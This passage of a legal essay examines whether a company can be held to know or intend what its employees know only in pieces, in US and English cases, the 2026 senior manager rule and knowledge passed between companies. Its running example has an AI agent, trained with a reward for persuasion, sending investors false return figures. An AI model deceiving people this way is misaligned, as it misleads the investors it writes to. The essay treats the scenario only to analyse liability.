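Westinghouse argued that no single employee had the complete guilty state of mind. There was no evidence that Smith knew about the certificate or that Bowers knew about the conflict. The Fourth Circuit refused to require that one person know about both, because companies would then set up separate offices that only signed certificates. It upheld penalties of $195,000, or $7,500 for each of 26 requests for payment.

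But the court did not adopt the wider rule that Harrison and the government wanted, which would have let a plaintiff piece together what the court called "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". Smith alone knew every fact that made the certificate false, and the court combined his knowledge with Bowers's act of sending it. If Smith had known only that General Physics had seen the confidential papers, and a colleague had known only that General Physics was bidding, Harrison would have needed the collective knowledge doctrine to win.

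The court compared this with *Grand Union* (1983), an Eleventh Circuit case about food stamps. Checkout cashiers in a grocery store accepted the stamps for goods the programme did not cover, and a head cashier certified that the sales were proper. The store was liable even if the head cashier did not know what the others were doing. In both cases, somebody knew about the wrongdoing and a colleague supplied the paperwork.

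The D.C. Circuit addressed the doctrine directly in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and report any that arose. At the same time, it was working for two companies on a project to clean up and recycle material from a government site in Tennessee, and one of its vice-presidents was an officer of the recyclers' trade association.

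The trial judge told the jury to treat the employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a "reasonably complete picture" of false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements. The judge tripled the damages and added civil penalties, for a total of about $6.5 million. The jury awarded $78 on the government's separate claim for breach of contract, which did not depend on what SAIC knew.

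The D.C. Circuit set aside the False Claims Act judgment. It said the trial judge's instruction allowed a jury to hold SAIC liable even if no employee knew about both the Commission's contract and the outside work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court called this "essentially negligence or mistake by another name". It had already ruled in *Saba v. Air France* (1996) that several employees' careless acts do not add up to wrongful corporate intent, and in a 2009 case against Philip Morris it had been "dubious" about collective intent.

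*SAIC* goes further than *LBS Bank*, since the court refused to combine employees' knowledge even to prove that the company knew something. Its main reason, however, was specific to the False Claims Act. Congress had already included deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard in the Act's definition of "knowingly" to cover companies whose structure keeps facts from the people filing claims, so the court saw no need for a second remedy. That argument is weaker for a criminal statute that uses only the word "knowingly".

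The government might have won without the instruction, because some employees who knew about the conflict rules also knew about the outside work. The appeal judges could not tell whether the jury had relied on those employees' knowledge or on the instruction, so they ordered a new trial. Both sides then asked the D.C. District Court to decide *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* without a trial, but the judge refused because what the company had known was still in dispute.

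### A pipeline explosion and some online pharmacies

Prosecutors came closest to getting courts to accept collective intent in a case against Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in September 2010, killing eight people. In *PG&E Charged With Obstruction*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced charges that included violating the Pipeline Safety Act and obstructing the federal investigation. The safety charges required proof that PG&E had acted knowingly and willfully.

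A grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence to bring charges, had indicted PG&E. The prosecutor had told the jurors that they could find a willful violation in "the actions of all of its employees", without identifying one guilty person. PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the charges. According to Courthouse News, its lawyer called the theory prejudicial at the hearing, and the prosecution replied that only a blatant violation such as perjury would justify dismissal.

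PG&E argued that no court had ever combined the intent of different employees to prove willfulness, but the judge sided with the prosecution in December 2015. According to Nyquist and colleagues, the judge answered that the prosecutor had not invited the grand jury to "aggregate innocent pieces of information". The grand jury could consider whether employees' knowledge of a duty and their disregard of it together showed that the company had willfully violated that duty.

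Nyquist and colleagues give good reasons to read this narrowly, even though it may sound like collective intent. A judge can dismiss charges over a mistake in grand jury proceedings only if the mistake harmed the defendant, so PG&E's challenge was hard to win. The judge also relied on the trucking cases, where a regulation required the company to act, indifference counted as willfulness, and the facts suggested that the company had deliberately disregarded its duty. Most fraud prosecutions involve neither such a duty nor such a broad definition of willfulness.

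At trial, however, the judge decided in an order of July 26, 2016, to tell the jurors that they could find PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had done so. On August 9, they convicted the company on five safety counts and one count of obstruction, and acquitted it on six other safety counts.

Business Crimes Bulletin's *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) attributes PG&E's conviction to the collective knowledge doctrine. The lawyer Steve Solow called the case the first decided in decades to hold a company liable on a theory of collective intent. The jury instruction doesn't support Solow's description. Adding up employees' knowledge may have helped to show that PG&E knew certain facts, but the instruction allowed jurors to convict only if they also found that at least one employee had acted willfully, although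 prosecutors never charged any employee.

FedEx raised the same objection in the same federal district in 2016. Prosecutors had accused it of knowingly and intentionally conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. FedEx said that the grand jury's instructions allowed a "collective mens rea". The judge refused to dismiss the charges that April, in part because FedEx had not shown that the instructions covered intent as well as knowledge. The government's written argument seems to have treated the instructions as covering only knowledge. Prosecutors dropped the case in June, soon after trial began, so it ended without a verdict on the point.

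A Massachusetts appeals court stated the distinction more explicitly in a 2011 case against the Springfield Terminal Railway. It explained that employees' knowledge may be added together when an offence requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness. In 2022, the same court added employees' knowledge together to find probable cause that a company had knowingly broken a law against labour trafficking.

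### What investors have to plead

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud face this problem from the start. A 1995 law requires their complaint to state particular facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter, usually before they can see the company's internal documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The Court did not settle whose state of mind counts when the defendant is a company, and the federal appeals courts disagree.

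The Fifth Circuit took a strict view in *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), looking only at the people who made the disputed statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it. An investor has to plead facts suggesting that one of them knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. If an engineer knows that a product is failing but had nothing to do with the press release praising it, the engineer's knowledge does not count.

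In *Dynex* (2008), the Second Circuit was more flexible about naming the guilty person. Investors in bonds backed by mobile-home loans had sued the issuer and two of its officers. The court said a complaint could succeed against a company without succeeding against any individual defendant, but it still had to support a strong inference that someone whose intent counted as the company's had the required state of mind. The court found that the investors' complaint did not support that inference.

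The Seventh Circuit explained how that might work in 2008, after the Supreme Court sent *Tellabs* back to it. Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none. Executives who knew the real figure would surely have approved such a dramatic announcement, so an investor could plead scienter against the company without being able to name the executive who lied.

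The Sixth Circuit chose a middle position in *Omnicare* (2014). It considers the state of mind of everyone on a list much like the Fifth Circuit's, and adds directors and senior managers who ratified, tolerated or recklessly disregarded the false statement after it came out. An investor can therefore rely on the state of mind of a senior manager who had no part in writing the statement. This test is narrower than the same court's *Bridgestone* decision (2005), which some lawyers had read as accepting collective scienter. The Third Circuit declined to accept or reject collective scienter in *Rahman v. Kid Brands* (2013).

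*Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) shows how hard Posner's route is to use. Investors alleged that the makers of a surgical gown had praised it publicly although several employees knew it had failed tests. The Second Circuit found these allegations insufficient because the complaint did not connect what those employees knew to the people responsible for the statements. It said that a court could infer a company's scienter from a sufficiently dramatic statement alone, but only in exceedingly rare cases.

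This disagreement is smaller than the name "collective scienter" suggests. Posner treated an outrageous falsehood as evidence that some real person knew the truth, without adding different people's knowledge together. The courts differ over whose state of mind counts and how much an investor must plead about those people, but none of these decisions lets an investor establish fraudulent intent by combining what several honest employees knew. In a 2009 article that Diamantis quotes, Bradley Bondi argued that doing so would conflict with the Supreme Court's distinction between scienter and negligence.

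### Is the doctrine a myth?

Hagemann and Grinstein went further in their 1997 article, *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*. They called the broadest version of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story" and argued that courts had never really convicted companies by adding up innocent facts. In their view, the tellers in *Bank of New England* may well have known that they were breaking the law, and the courts in that case and its predecessors had implicitly required willful blindness by the company.

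They have a strong case on intent. Nyquist and colleagues likewise note that the First Circuit looked to one head teller when it assessed the bank's willfulness. In *LBS Bank*, *Westinghouse* and *SAIC*, evidence about individuals could also support a verdict without aggregation. But it is harder to call collective knowledge a myth, because the *Sawyer* court convicted a trucking company after combining what different employees knew, and Massachusetts still allows prosecutors to prove knowledge that way.

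In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott, a law student at the University of Chicago, points out a contradiction in the willful-blindness account: if the employees' knowledge belongs to the company, the company already knows what it is supposedly avoiding. This objection works against the strong reading of collective knowledge, but on the weak reading, a company can know several facts and still avoid the conclusion that follows from them.

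The best argument for adding up employees' knowledge is that large companies would otherwise escape liability. In a small firm, one person usually knows enough to be guilty. Elliott also cites the criminologist William Black, who described businesses organised in a way that leads them to commit fraud without anyone ordering it or employees agreeing to it. For instance, managers might set impossible profit targets and underfund the compliance department.

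Elliott's main example, *Bank of New England*, is weaker than his argument. The customer gave each set of checks to a single teller, but Elliott says the customer used a different teller for each transaction, so that no teller saw the total.

Diamantis (2016) gives two better examples in *Corporate Criminal Minds*. Barclays admitted in 2010 that it had broken US sanctions. A judge was astonished that prosecutors had charged no individuals, but they told him they could not prove anyone's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. After an investigation of more than a year, General Motors admitted hiding a fatal defect in its ignition switches, and the prosecutor told critics who wanted individuals charged that criminal intent "can be hard to prove". Both companies still signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold off as long as the company meets certain conditions, and General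 Motors forfeited $900 million.

Diamantis still thinks collective knowledge makes an existing problem worse, because respondeat superior already holds companies liable when they look more like victims. He cites Sun-Diamond, a growers' company whose lobbyist defrauded it to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. A court upheld charges against the company because the lobbyist might also have meant to help it. If prosecutors could also combine innocent employees' knowledge, they could convict companies in which nobody had done anything wrong.

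Elliott gives an example of that danger. An employee of a tax preparer files a return without knowing that it contains false information. A colleague knows, but is home sick that day. On a broad view of the doctrine, the firm knowingly filed a false return. In *United States v. Shortt Accounting* (1986), the Ninth Circuit refused to let a tax preparer escape a perjury charge by having an innocent employee sign the return. In both cases one person signs and another knows, but in *Shortt* somebody who knew the truth helped bring about the false return. A rule that requires such a person would cover the certifying office that worried the Fourth Circuit, but not the sick colleague's employer. It would also not cover the kind of firm that Black described, where there may be no such person.

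### The Justice Department steps back

Federal prosecutors now say they have little interest in testing these limits. On June 10, 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". Under guidelines issued a day earlier, prosecutors are not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures".

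In December 2025, Galeotti and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche extended the message to corporate crime in general. Prosecutors should normally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct counts as the company's. Galeotti said there could be exceptions.

Nyquist and colleagues, who report these statements, think the policy changes little in court because the doctrine was already narrow. Their clients would welcome that reading, but the opinions in *LBS Bank* and *SAIC* support it. The policy could matter more in settlement talks, where a company may pay rather than risk a judge accepting a doubtful theory.

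The policy is also easy to reverse. Nyquist and colleagues warn that a later administration could still bring charges over conduct from this period, and state prosecutors can follow their own courts' rules. The policy also doesn't stop whistleblowers from suing. Harrison won his case against Westinghouse even though the government declined to take it over.

### Knowledge and fraud in the investor messages

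In version one of the investor-messages example, A, B, C and D work for the same company. Suppose first that a statute made it a crime to run an investor service knowing that it sends out false statements. A court that followed the Massachusetts rule and the strong reading could pool what A and C knew and find that the company knew the service sent out false statements. A court that followed *SAIC* would instead ask whether any one employee knew this, or whether the company had been reckless or deliberately ignorant. A prosecutor could not show in either court that the company knew the 9% message was false.

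An offence that requires intent to defraud is much harder to prove. A wanted to measure the model's errors, B wanted more investors to sign agreements, C wanted to send a lot of messages, and D worked out the fund's return correctly. B comes closest to intending fraud, because B rewarded the model for persuading people. But B could want signatures without wanting to get them by lying, and leaving out a truthfulness test looks more like carelessness than intent. Under *First Equity* and *LBS Bank*, the company did not intend to defraud anyone, however much its employees knew between them.

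The PG&E ruling of 2015 would not help the prosecutor either. The theory in that case was that employees knew about duties the law imposed on the company and disregarded them. In the example, nobody is required to check the messages. An investor suing for securities fraud could not use Posner's inference, because it assumes that executives approve a dramatic announcement before it goes out, and nobody approved this one.

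The result could be different if A had emailed B about the 11% error rate before training began, and B, who also knew the model would be writing to investors, had gone ahead because the extra agreements were worth it. A jury would still have to decide whether B meant to deceive investors or only accepted the risk that the model would. But because B knew about the danger when choosing the reward, the jury could reason about B as it would about the salesman who knew the return was 4%. If it found that B intended the deception, the company could not defend itself by pointing out that C, who sent the messages, knew nothing about it.

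## How English law decides whose mind counts as the company's

In the American cases, the employee with the guilty mind could be a truck driver or a bank teller. English criminal law also requires one person to have the whole guilty mind, but traditionally that person must be at the top of the company. Under the identification doctrine, a company has a guilty mind only if its "directing mind and will" has one. Viscount Haldane introduced that phrase in a 1915 shipping case, and judges have argued ever since about how junior a person it can cover.

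The doctrine matters only for offences that require fault. The Law Commission reports that courts convicted companies and other organisations more than 5,000 times in the year to September 2020, though it warns that the figures contain some errors. Many of those convictions were for strict liability offences, such as breaches of environmental rules, where a company is generally liable for whatever its employees do.

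### A shilling off washing powder

The leading case began in 1969, when a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at 2s 11d instead of the usual 3s 11d. The shop ran out of the cheaper packets and an assistant put out full-price ones. The store manager failed to notice, and a customer had to pay the full price.

Tesco faced a charge under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968. The Act gave a company a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco blamed a store manager, so the House of Lords had to decide whether he was a different person from the company. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (Reid, Morris and colleagues, 1971), the judges held that he was, and Tesco won.

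Lord Reid reasoned that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers "speak and act as the company", while their subordinates carry out orders. He accepted that if a board delegates part of its management to someone with full discretion to act independently, that person can act as the company within the limits of the delegation. But Tesco's board had kept control through a chain of regional and district supervisors, whom the store manager had to obey.

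The judges used slightly different tests. Lord Diplock relied mainly on the company's constitution, its formal rules about who holds which powers. Viscount Dilhorne looked for whoever actually controlled the company's operations, or part of them, without being under anyone's orders. Both tests would identify the owner of a corner shop, but in a large bank they can identify different people, which became important in the Barclays case.

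*Nattrass* drew criticism almost at once. In May 1971, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained in Parliament that nobody had expected a large firm to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the decision had not significantly affected the protection the Act gave. Fletcher-Cooke's complaint has held up better than the minister's reply. Prosecutors can convict a small company fairly easily, because its owner usually knows what is going on and has full control. A large company is harder to convict because the people who know what is going on often don't control the company.

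### Lord Hoffmann's three kinds of rule

*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) offered a more flexible approach. It was an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council, a court of senior British judges that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Two senior employees of an investment company had secretly bought a large stake in another company. They had general authority to make investments, and the purchase was lawful. But the law required an investor to notify the regulator once it knew it held a stake that large, and the two deliberately did not do so. The company's board knew nothing about the purchase, so the company argued that it had not known either.

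Lord Hoffmann answered by dividing the rules of attribution into three kinds, which Davis set out in *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018). A company's primary rules determine which formal decisions count as its own, such as a board resolution or a unanimous agreement of the shareholders. The general rules are those of agency and vicarious liability, which apply to people as well as companies. Under these rules, a company is bound by a contract its sales manager signs, or has to pay when its delivery driver runs someone over.

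Sometimes neither the primary rules of attribution nor the general rules are suitable. A criminal statute usually requires the defendant's own guilty mind, so an employee's guilty mind can't be attributed to the company under the general rules. Relying on the primary rules alone would let almost every company escape liability, because few boards pass a resolution to commit a crime. If the court thinks the statute was meant to apply to companies, it has to make a special rule of attribution for it, using the statute's wording, content and policy to determine whose act or knowledge was meant to count as the company's.

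In *Meridian*, the statute was meant to ensure the market learned quickly who was buying. If only the board's knowledge had counted, a company could have delayed its duty to report by not watching its investment managers closely. Lord Hoffmann therefore attributed to the company the knowledge of the people with authority "to do the deal", and the company lost.

This could have opened a route to aggregation in England, because a court that is free to decide whose knowledge counts could in principle combine what several people know. But aggregation was unnecessary in *Meridian*, where both employees knew everything that mattered, and English criminal courts have been reluctant to go even as far as *Meridian* did. In *R v St Regis Paper Co* (2011), the Court of Appeal refused to attribute to a company the guilty mind of the manager it had put in charge of its environmental duties. Davis treats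 *Nattrass* as the test for any offence that requires a guilty mind, unless the legislation indicates a broader test.

### Three refusals to add people together

The best-known English case rejecting aggregation is *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), in which an estate agent gave the buyers of a bungalow a misleadingly good account of it. The owner knew the bungalow had suffered from subsidence but did not know what the agent was telling people. The agent did not know that what he said was untrue. The buyers sued for deceit, which requires a dishonest statement, and lost. The trial judge, Devlin, reasoned that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

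Dishonesty depends on what a person believes while speaking, and nobody in *Armstrong* made the statement believing it was false. The salesman and the accountant in the American example were in much the same position.

The other two refusals followed disasters. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin, the officer who should have made sure they were closed did not, and the captain had no light on the bridge to warn him that they were open. In *R v HM Coroner for East Kent, ex parte Spooner*, relatives of the dead argued that the failings of several people could together make the company guilty of manslaughter.

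Lord Justice Bingham was prepared to accept that a company could commit manslaughter, but he rejected the argument from aggregation. A prosecutor cannot strengthen a weak case against one person with evidence against someone else, and he thought the same applied to a company. He required evidence that the company itself was guilty, which meant finding a guilty person who could stand for it. Prosecutors later charged the ferry company, and in 1990 the judge told the jury to acquit it because the prosecution had not found such a person.

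*Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)* followed a 1997 crash at Southall in west London, where a passenger train passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal whether a company could be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence without proof that any particular person was guilty of it. There was a reasonable argument that it could. Gross negligence depends on how badly someone behaved, and a prosecutor need not prove a state of mind, so the prosecutor should not need to identify a directing mind.

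The court accepted that a prosecutor need not prove a state of mind but still answered no. Identification, it held, decides whose conduct counts as the company's as well as whose thoughts do. It also refused to widen the crime by borrowing from the civil law of negligence, under which an employer can be liable for its employees' carelessness. (Parliament created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter in 2007.)

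Lawyers often cite these three decisions together, but only *Armstrong* was about facts that different people knew. *Spooner* and the Southall case were about adding up careless conduct. So there is less direct English authority against pooling employees' knowledge in a criminal case than lawyers might assume from the usual citations, but there is even less in favour of it. Courts that refuse to combine several people's careless conduct also seem unlikely to combine several people's innocent knowledge.

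English courts do combine one person's knowledge with another's act when the person who knows uses the person who doesn't. *R v Varley & Ors* (Gross, Richards and Hamblen, 2019) discusses an 1884 case in which a man named Butt collected money for his employer and accounted for only part of it. A clerk who didn't know this entered the lower figure in the cash book. The court upheld Butt's conviction for falsifying the accounts because he had made the entry through the clerk's "innocent hands".

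Lawyers call this innocent agency, and it applies only when the person who knows intentionally brings about the act. Butt did so, but the bungalow's owner didn't know what the agent was saying. The American *Shortt* case relied on much the same idea.

### Who could commit Barclays

The most important modern test of the identification doctrine arose from the 2008 banking crisis. To avoid a government bailout, Barclays raised £4.4 billion from investors in June and another £6.8 billion in November, some of it from Qatar. The June prospectus listed a 1.5% commission for the Qatari investors.

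Prosecutors at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleged that Qatar had insisted on 3.25%, and that Barclays disguised the difference as a £42 million fee for advisory services, under a one-page agreement that did not specify the services. A second advisory agreement, in October, was for £280 million. Barclays also lent Qatar $3 billion, which the SFO said was meant to pay for Qatar's investment in Barclays. The law did not allow a company to help someone buy its shares in that way.

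The SFO charged the bank and several executives. John Varley was chief executive, Chris Lucas was finance director, and Roger Jenkins ran the bank's investment management business in the Middle East. Their seniority was not in doubt, but the difficulty was that the executives who negotiated these deals could not approve them, as Davis's account of the board papers shows.

| Transaction | Who led the negotiations | Who could commit the bank |
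|---|---|---|
| June share issue | Varley and Jenkins | The board and its finance committee |
| November capital raising | Varley and Jenkins | The board and its finance committee, then the chairman and Varley acting jointly |
| $3 billion loan | Mainly Varley and Jenkins | The group credit committee |

Varley sat on the finance committee, but non-executive directors had to form a majority at its meetings. None of the accused sat on the credit committee, which had approved the loan on the condition that Qatar did not use it to buy into Barclays. According to the SFO's own evidence, the executives hid the real purpose of the agreements and the loan from the board and both committees.

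The Crown Court judge dismissed all the charges against the bank in *SFO v Barclays PLC and others* (Jay, 2018). The SFO asked the High Court for permission to bring them again, and Davis refused in November 2018. Both judges assumed for the sake of argument that the SFO's allegations were true.

Davis's reasoning follows Lord Reid's closely. The executives were not the bank's directing mind for every purpose. They could have been its directing mind for these transactions only if they had full discretion over them, which they lacked because they had to answer to the committees. They had authority to negotiate but not "to do the deal". The court also could not attribute Varley's and Lucas's knowledge to the board, because they had not told the board what they knew.

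The SFO replied that the court should look at who was really in control. It relied on *El Ajou* (1993), a civil case in which a company's chairman received the proceeds of a fraud on its behalf. The court attributed his knowledge to the company even though he played no part in running it generally and the board had passed no resolution giving him authority over the transaction. Davis thought that case was different because the board had in practice left the whole transaction to the chairman, whereas Barclays' board and committees had kept the final say. He wrote that in Barclays' case "the form is the substance", since the judge who had studied the evidence had found that the committees were not rubber stamps.

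He also imagined the finance committee looking harder at the advisory agreements and stopping the share issue. On the SFO's argument, the bank would still have been guilty of conspiracy, which he found extraordinary. That result is less odd than he makes it sound, because conspiracy is complete when people agree, even if somebody then stops them. But his broader worry about convicting a company of dishonesty when the body with power to decide was itself deceived is reasonable.

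Medcroft and Sagan (2023) argue in *Reforming corporate criminal liability* that the case exposed the gaps *Nattrass* had left, as the bank pointed to its decision-making policies and the SFO to the people it said were left to do the deal. Red Lion Chambers, a set of barristers, says the resulting standard is impossibly high for all but very small companies, because most modern companies are designed so that nobody has full discretion without answering to someone else. Davis replied that large companies have to delegate, and that it would be wrong to presume they do it to avoid prosecution.

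### The wrong case for reform?

Reformers often cited *Barclays* as a reason to change the law. Cohen-Lask, in *Identification principle on target?* (2024), argues that they misread the case, because the rule Parliament then adopted would not have changed the outcome. She is a partner at Corker Binning, which represented Varley, but her argument still deserves an answer.

The outcome of the executives' cases gives her some support. Jay ruled in April 2019 that they had no case to answer either, partly because only the bank could have made the statements in its prospectuses. The bank was already out of the case, so his ruling left nobody to convict. Gross and colleagues rejected his reasoning about the prospectuses, because the June prospectus included a statement that the directors accepted responsibility for its contents. But Varley was acquitted for lack of evidence, and in February 2020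 a jury acquitted Jenkins and two other executives. The SFO had dropped the case against Lucas because of his health. A rule that makes a company liable for its senior managers' crimes cannot apply if no senior manager committed one.

However, the 2018 rulings assumed that the executives had been dishonest. On that assumption, the new rule would probably have let the charges against the bank go to trial, because it doesn't require a manager to have the final say. Cohen-Lask seems to be right about how the case would have ended, but the case still illustrates how narrow the old test was.

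Another reason not to rely on *Barclays* in an argument about divided knowledge is that the SFO did not need to combine what innocent employees knew. It alleged that a few executives each knew the advisory agreements were a sham. The case against the bank failed because of the limits of those executives' power to decide, a problem that Parliament's reform dealt with.

### The senior manager rule

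Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced the senior manager rule for economic crimes such as fraud, bribery and money laundering. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which covers every offence, replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act became law (Hargreaves, 2026, *Section 250*).

A prosecutor using section 250 has to prove that a senior manager of a company or partnership committed an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The organisation is then guilty of the same offence. Prosecutors can still use the old identification doctrine as well.

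A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in deciding how to manage or organise the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in managing or organising them. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) say that the definition can include people in "strategic compliance roles" and the head of a function such as human resources, and that "substantial" refers to the activity's importance to the business as a whole. The notes give the government's view and do not bind a court. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that regional managers and senior project managers could also qualify.

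A manager acts within their authority if the act is of a kind they were allowed to do, or that someone in that job would ordinarily do. They don't need permission to commit the crime itself, since requiring that would defeat the purpose of the rule. The Home Office gives the example of a chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances, which is within their authority because making statements about the finances is part of the job, even though nobody authorised the lie.

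The company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps to prevent the crime, as it can under the separate offences of failing to prevent bribery or fraud. The prosecutor also doesn't have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company, so the English rule goes further than American respondeat superior. Slaughter and May point out that if a senior manager defrauds the company, the company could in theory be guilty of the fraud as well as its victim. A prosecutor would probably not want to bring that case, but the law leaves the decision to the prosecutor's judgment.

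The company is not liable if all of the conduct took place outside the UK and the company would not have been guilty had it done the same thing itself. This protects, for instance, a foreign company whose British manager in Singapore commits an offence that UK law applies to British citizens anywhere. It gives less protection to a company registered in the UK. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that such a company can still be liable for bribery that takes place entirely overseas.

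Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will interpret these definitions. Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (February 2026) described the SFO as looking for opportunities to use the 2023 rule. Osborne Clarke reported on 20 July 2026 that prosecutors had brought no proceedings under it, two and a half years after it took effect.

### Does it help when knowledge is divided?

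Section 250 applies when "a senior manager" commits an offence, so if the offence requires knowledge, that manager must have it. The new rule greatly increases the number of people whose guilt counts as the company's, but it does not change the elements of the offence.

A prosecutor would gain little by arguing that "a senior manager" can mean several, although English statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural. Two managers can commit a crime together by each doing part of the act, but each still needs the state of mind that the offence requires. If one knows half the facts and the other knows the rest, neither has committed the offence.

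An example in 25 Bedford Row's *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* shows how much the rule changes and what its limits are. A senior manager at a well-run ferry company is responsible for closing the bow doors. Tired and drunk, he presses the wrong button and falls asleep, and the ferry capsizes. If he is guilty of manslaughter, the company is too. If a junior employee makes the same mistake, the company is not guilty, at least under this rule. 25 Bedford Row, a barristers' chambers, thinks this makes little sense, and it is a strange way to decide which company deserves punishment.

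Section 250 is harder to apply to the real ferry disaster at Zeebrugge, where the man who should have closed the doors was an assistant bosun. He would not count as a senior manager on any sensible reading. If the fault lay in many small failures, none of them criminal by itself, the relatives would be no better off under section 250 than they were in *Spooner*.

Still, the rule should make it easier to find a complete guilty mind in some companies. Staff tend to report facts upwards, but a board may see a one-page summary once a quarter, while the head of a division reads the incident reports and attends the meetings where someone connects the facts. The division head's knowledge was usually irrelevant to the company's guilt under *Nattrass*, but it can now be decisive.

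### Promoting A and C

At common law, a prosecutor in version one of the investor-messages example would probably lose before the court considered what the four employees knew, because none of them looks like a directing mind. One of them would qualify only if the board had given that person full control of something like investor communications, with nobody to answer to. Even if A sat on the board, *Barclays* suggests that test results A never mentioned would not count as the board's knowledge.

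Suppose instead that A is the company's head of model evaluation and C is its head of deployment. Could either be a senior manager under section 250? For A, that depends on what the job involves. If A decides which models are fit to release, and the company's business depends on those models, A plays a significant role in organising a substantial part of that business. The Home Office's reference to strategic compliance roles would help the prosecutor here. If A only runs tests and sends the results to whoever makes the decision, A is more like a specialist, despite the senior job title.

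C is the stronger candidate because C both runs the system that writes to investors and decides whether anyone checks its messages. This work is hard to dismiss as minor in a company that relies on investors' money.

Even after promotion, though, each of them still knows only part of what is needed for the calculation. An American court could combine their knowledge on the strong reading. Under section 250, both count as senior managers, but an English court has no way to combine what they know.

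A prosecutor might do better to concentrate on C alone. Recklessness can be enough under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, and the risk need not be large. If C suspected that a few messages contained mistakes, and it was unreasonable to send them unchecked given what C knew, C may have been reckless without knowing anything about the 11%. The prosecutor would have to prove what C actually suspected, and that C was at least reckless about whether a false message would persuade someone to invest. It is also unclear whether C "makes" a statement that an AI agent wrote and no person read.

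Now suppose the company holds a launch meeting at which A presents both error rates and B explains the reward. C calculates that about 550 messages a month will be false and launches anyway because sales are behind target. C's recklessness is much easier to prove in this case. If the rest of the offence is proved and C is a senior manager, the company is guilty under section 250. At common law it could still avoid liability by showing that C answered to the board for decisions like this one.

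The meeting was good practice, and the company could have avoided the offence by acting on what it learned. But the meeting gives it no defence if C goes ahead. At most, the company could ask prosecutors to treat its compliance programme as a reason not to charge it. A rival that never brought A, B and C together would face much less risk of liability under section 250, even if its agent sent the same messages.

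## Carrying knowledge from one company to another

The company could hold that launch meeting because it employed A, B and C. In version two of the investor-messages example, the developer employs A, the fine-tuner employs B, and the deployer employs C and D. Nobody has the authority to call all four to a meeting, and the developer may never have heard of the deployer.

Combining employees' knowledge also depends on having a single employer, because courts attribute each employee's knowledge to the employer before adding it up. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) explains that courts have traditionally made this attribution through the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of another person or company, called the principal. In *Bank of New England*, the tellers and the project coordinator had a common principal, the bank. A developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer usually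 have no common principal. They are buyers and sellers, and the law doesn't treat a buyer as knowing something merely because its supplier does.

A few doctrines can still connect separate companies. Agency law can attribute one company's knowledge to another. Conspiracy and aiding and abetting make a company liable for its part in someone else's wrong without attributing that party's knowledge to it, so they help only if someone had a guilty mind to begin with.

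### What the roofers knew

In 2018, the Eleventh Circuit held Florida homeowners to terms of sale they had never seen. Tamko had printed the terms on the packaging of its roof shingles, which the homeowners didn't see because their roofers unwrapped the shingles. The court relied partly on the rule that what an agent learns on the job generally counts as known to the principal. The roofers were not the homeowners' employees, so this rule can apply between separate businesses.

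The court cited section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow. Under that section, a principal has notice of a fact if its agent knows it or has reason to know it, and the fact is material to the agent's duties to the principal. ("Agent" here means a person or company, not an AI agent.)

The rule has two main exceptions. It does not apply if the agent acts against the principal's interests or owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret. The first exception is usually narrow. The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction about an agent's acts, covers only an agent who acted "solely" for their own or a third party's purposes. The secrecy exception could matter more for AI, since companies often share test results under confidentiality agreements. If the developer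 tells the fine-tuner about the 11% error rate in confidence, the fine-tuner's customer does not automatically have notice of it.

A court also can't charge the agent with everything the deployer knows, because knowledge is imputed only from agent to principal. Section 5.03 is a civil rule, and it includes facts that the agent merely had reason to know. Having reason to know would not satisfy a criminal offence that requires actual knowledge.

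### Workday's rejections

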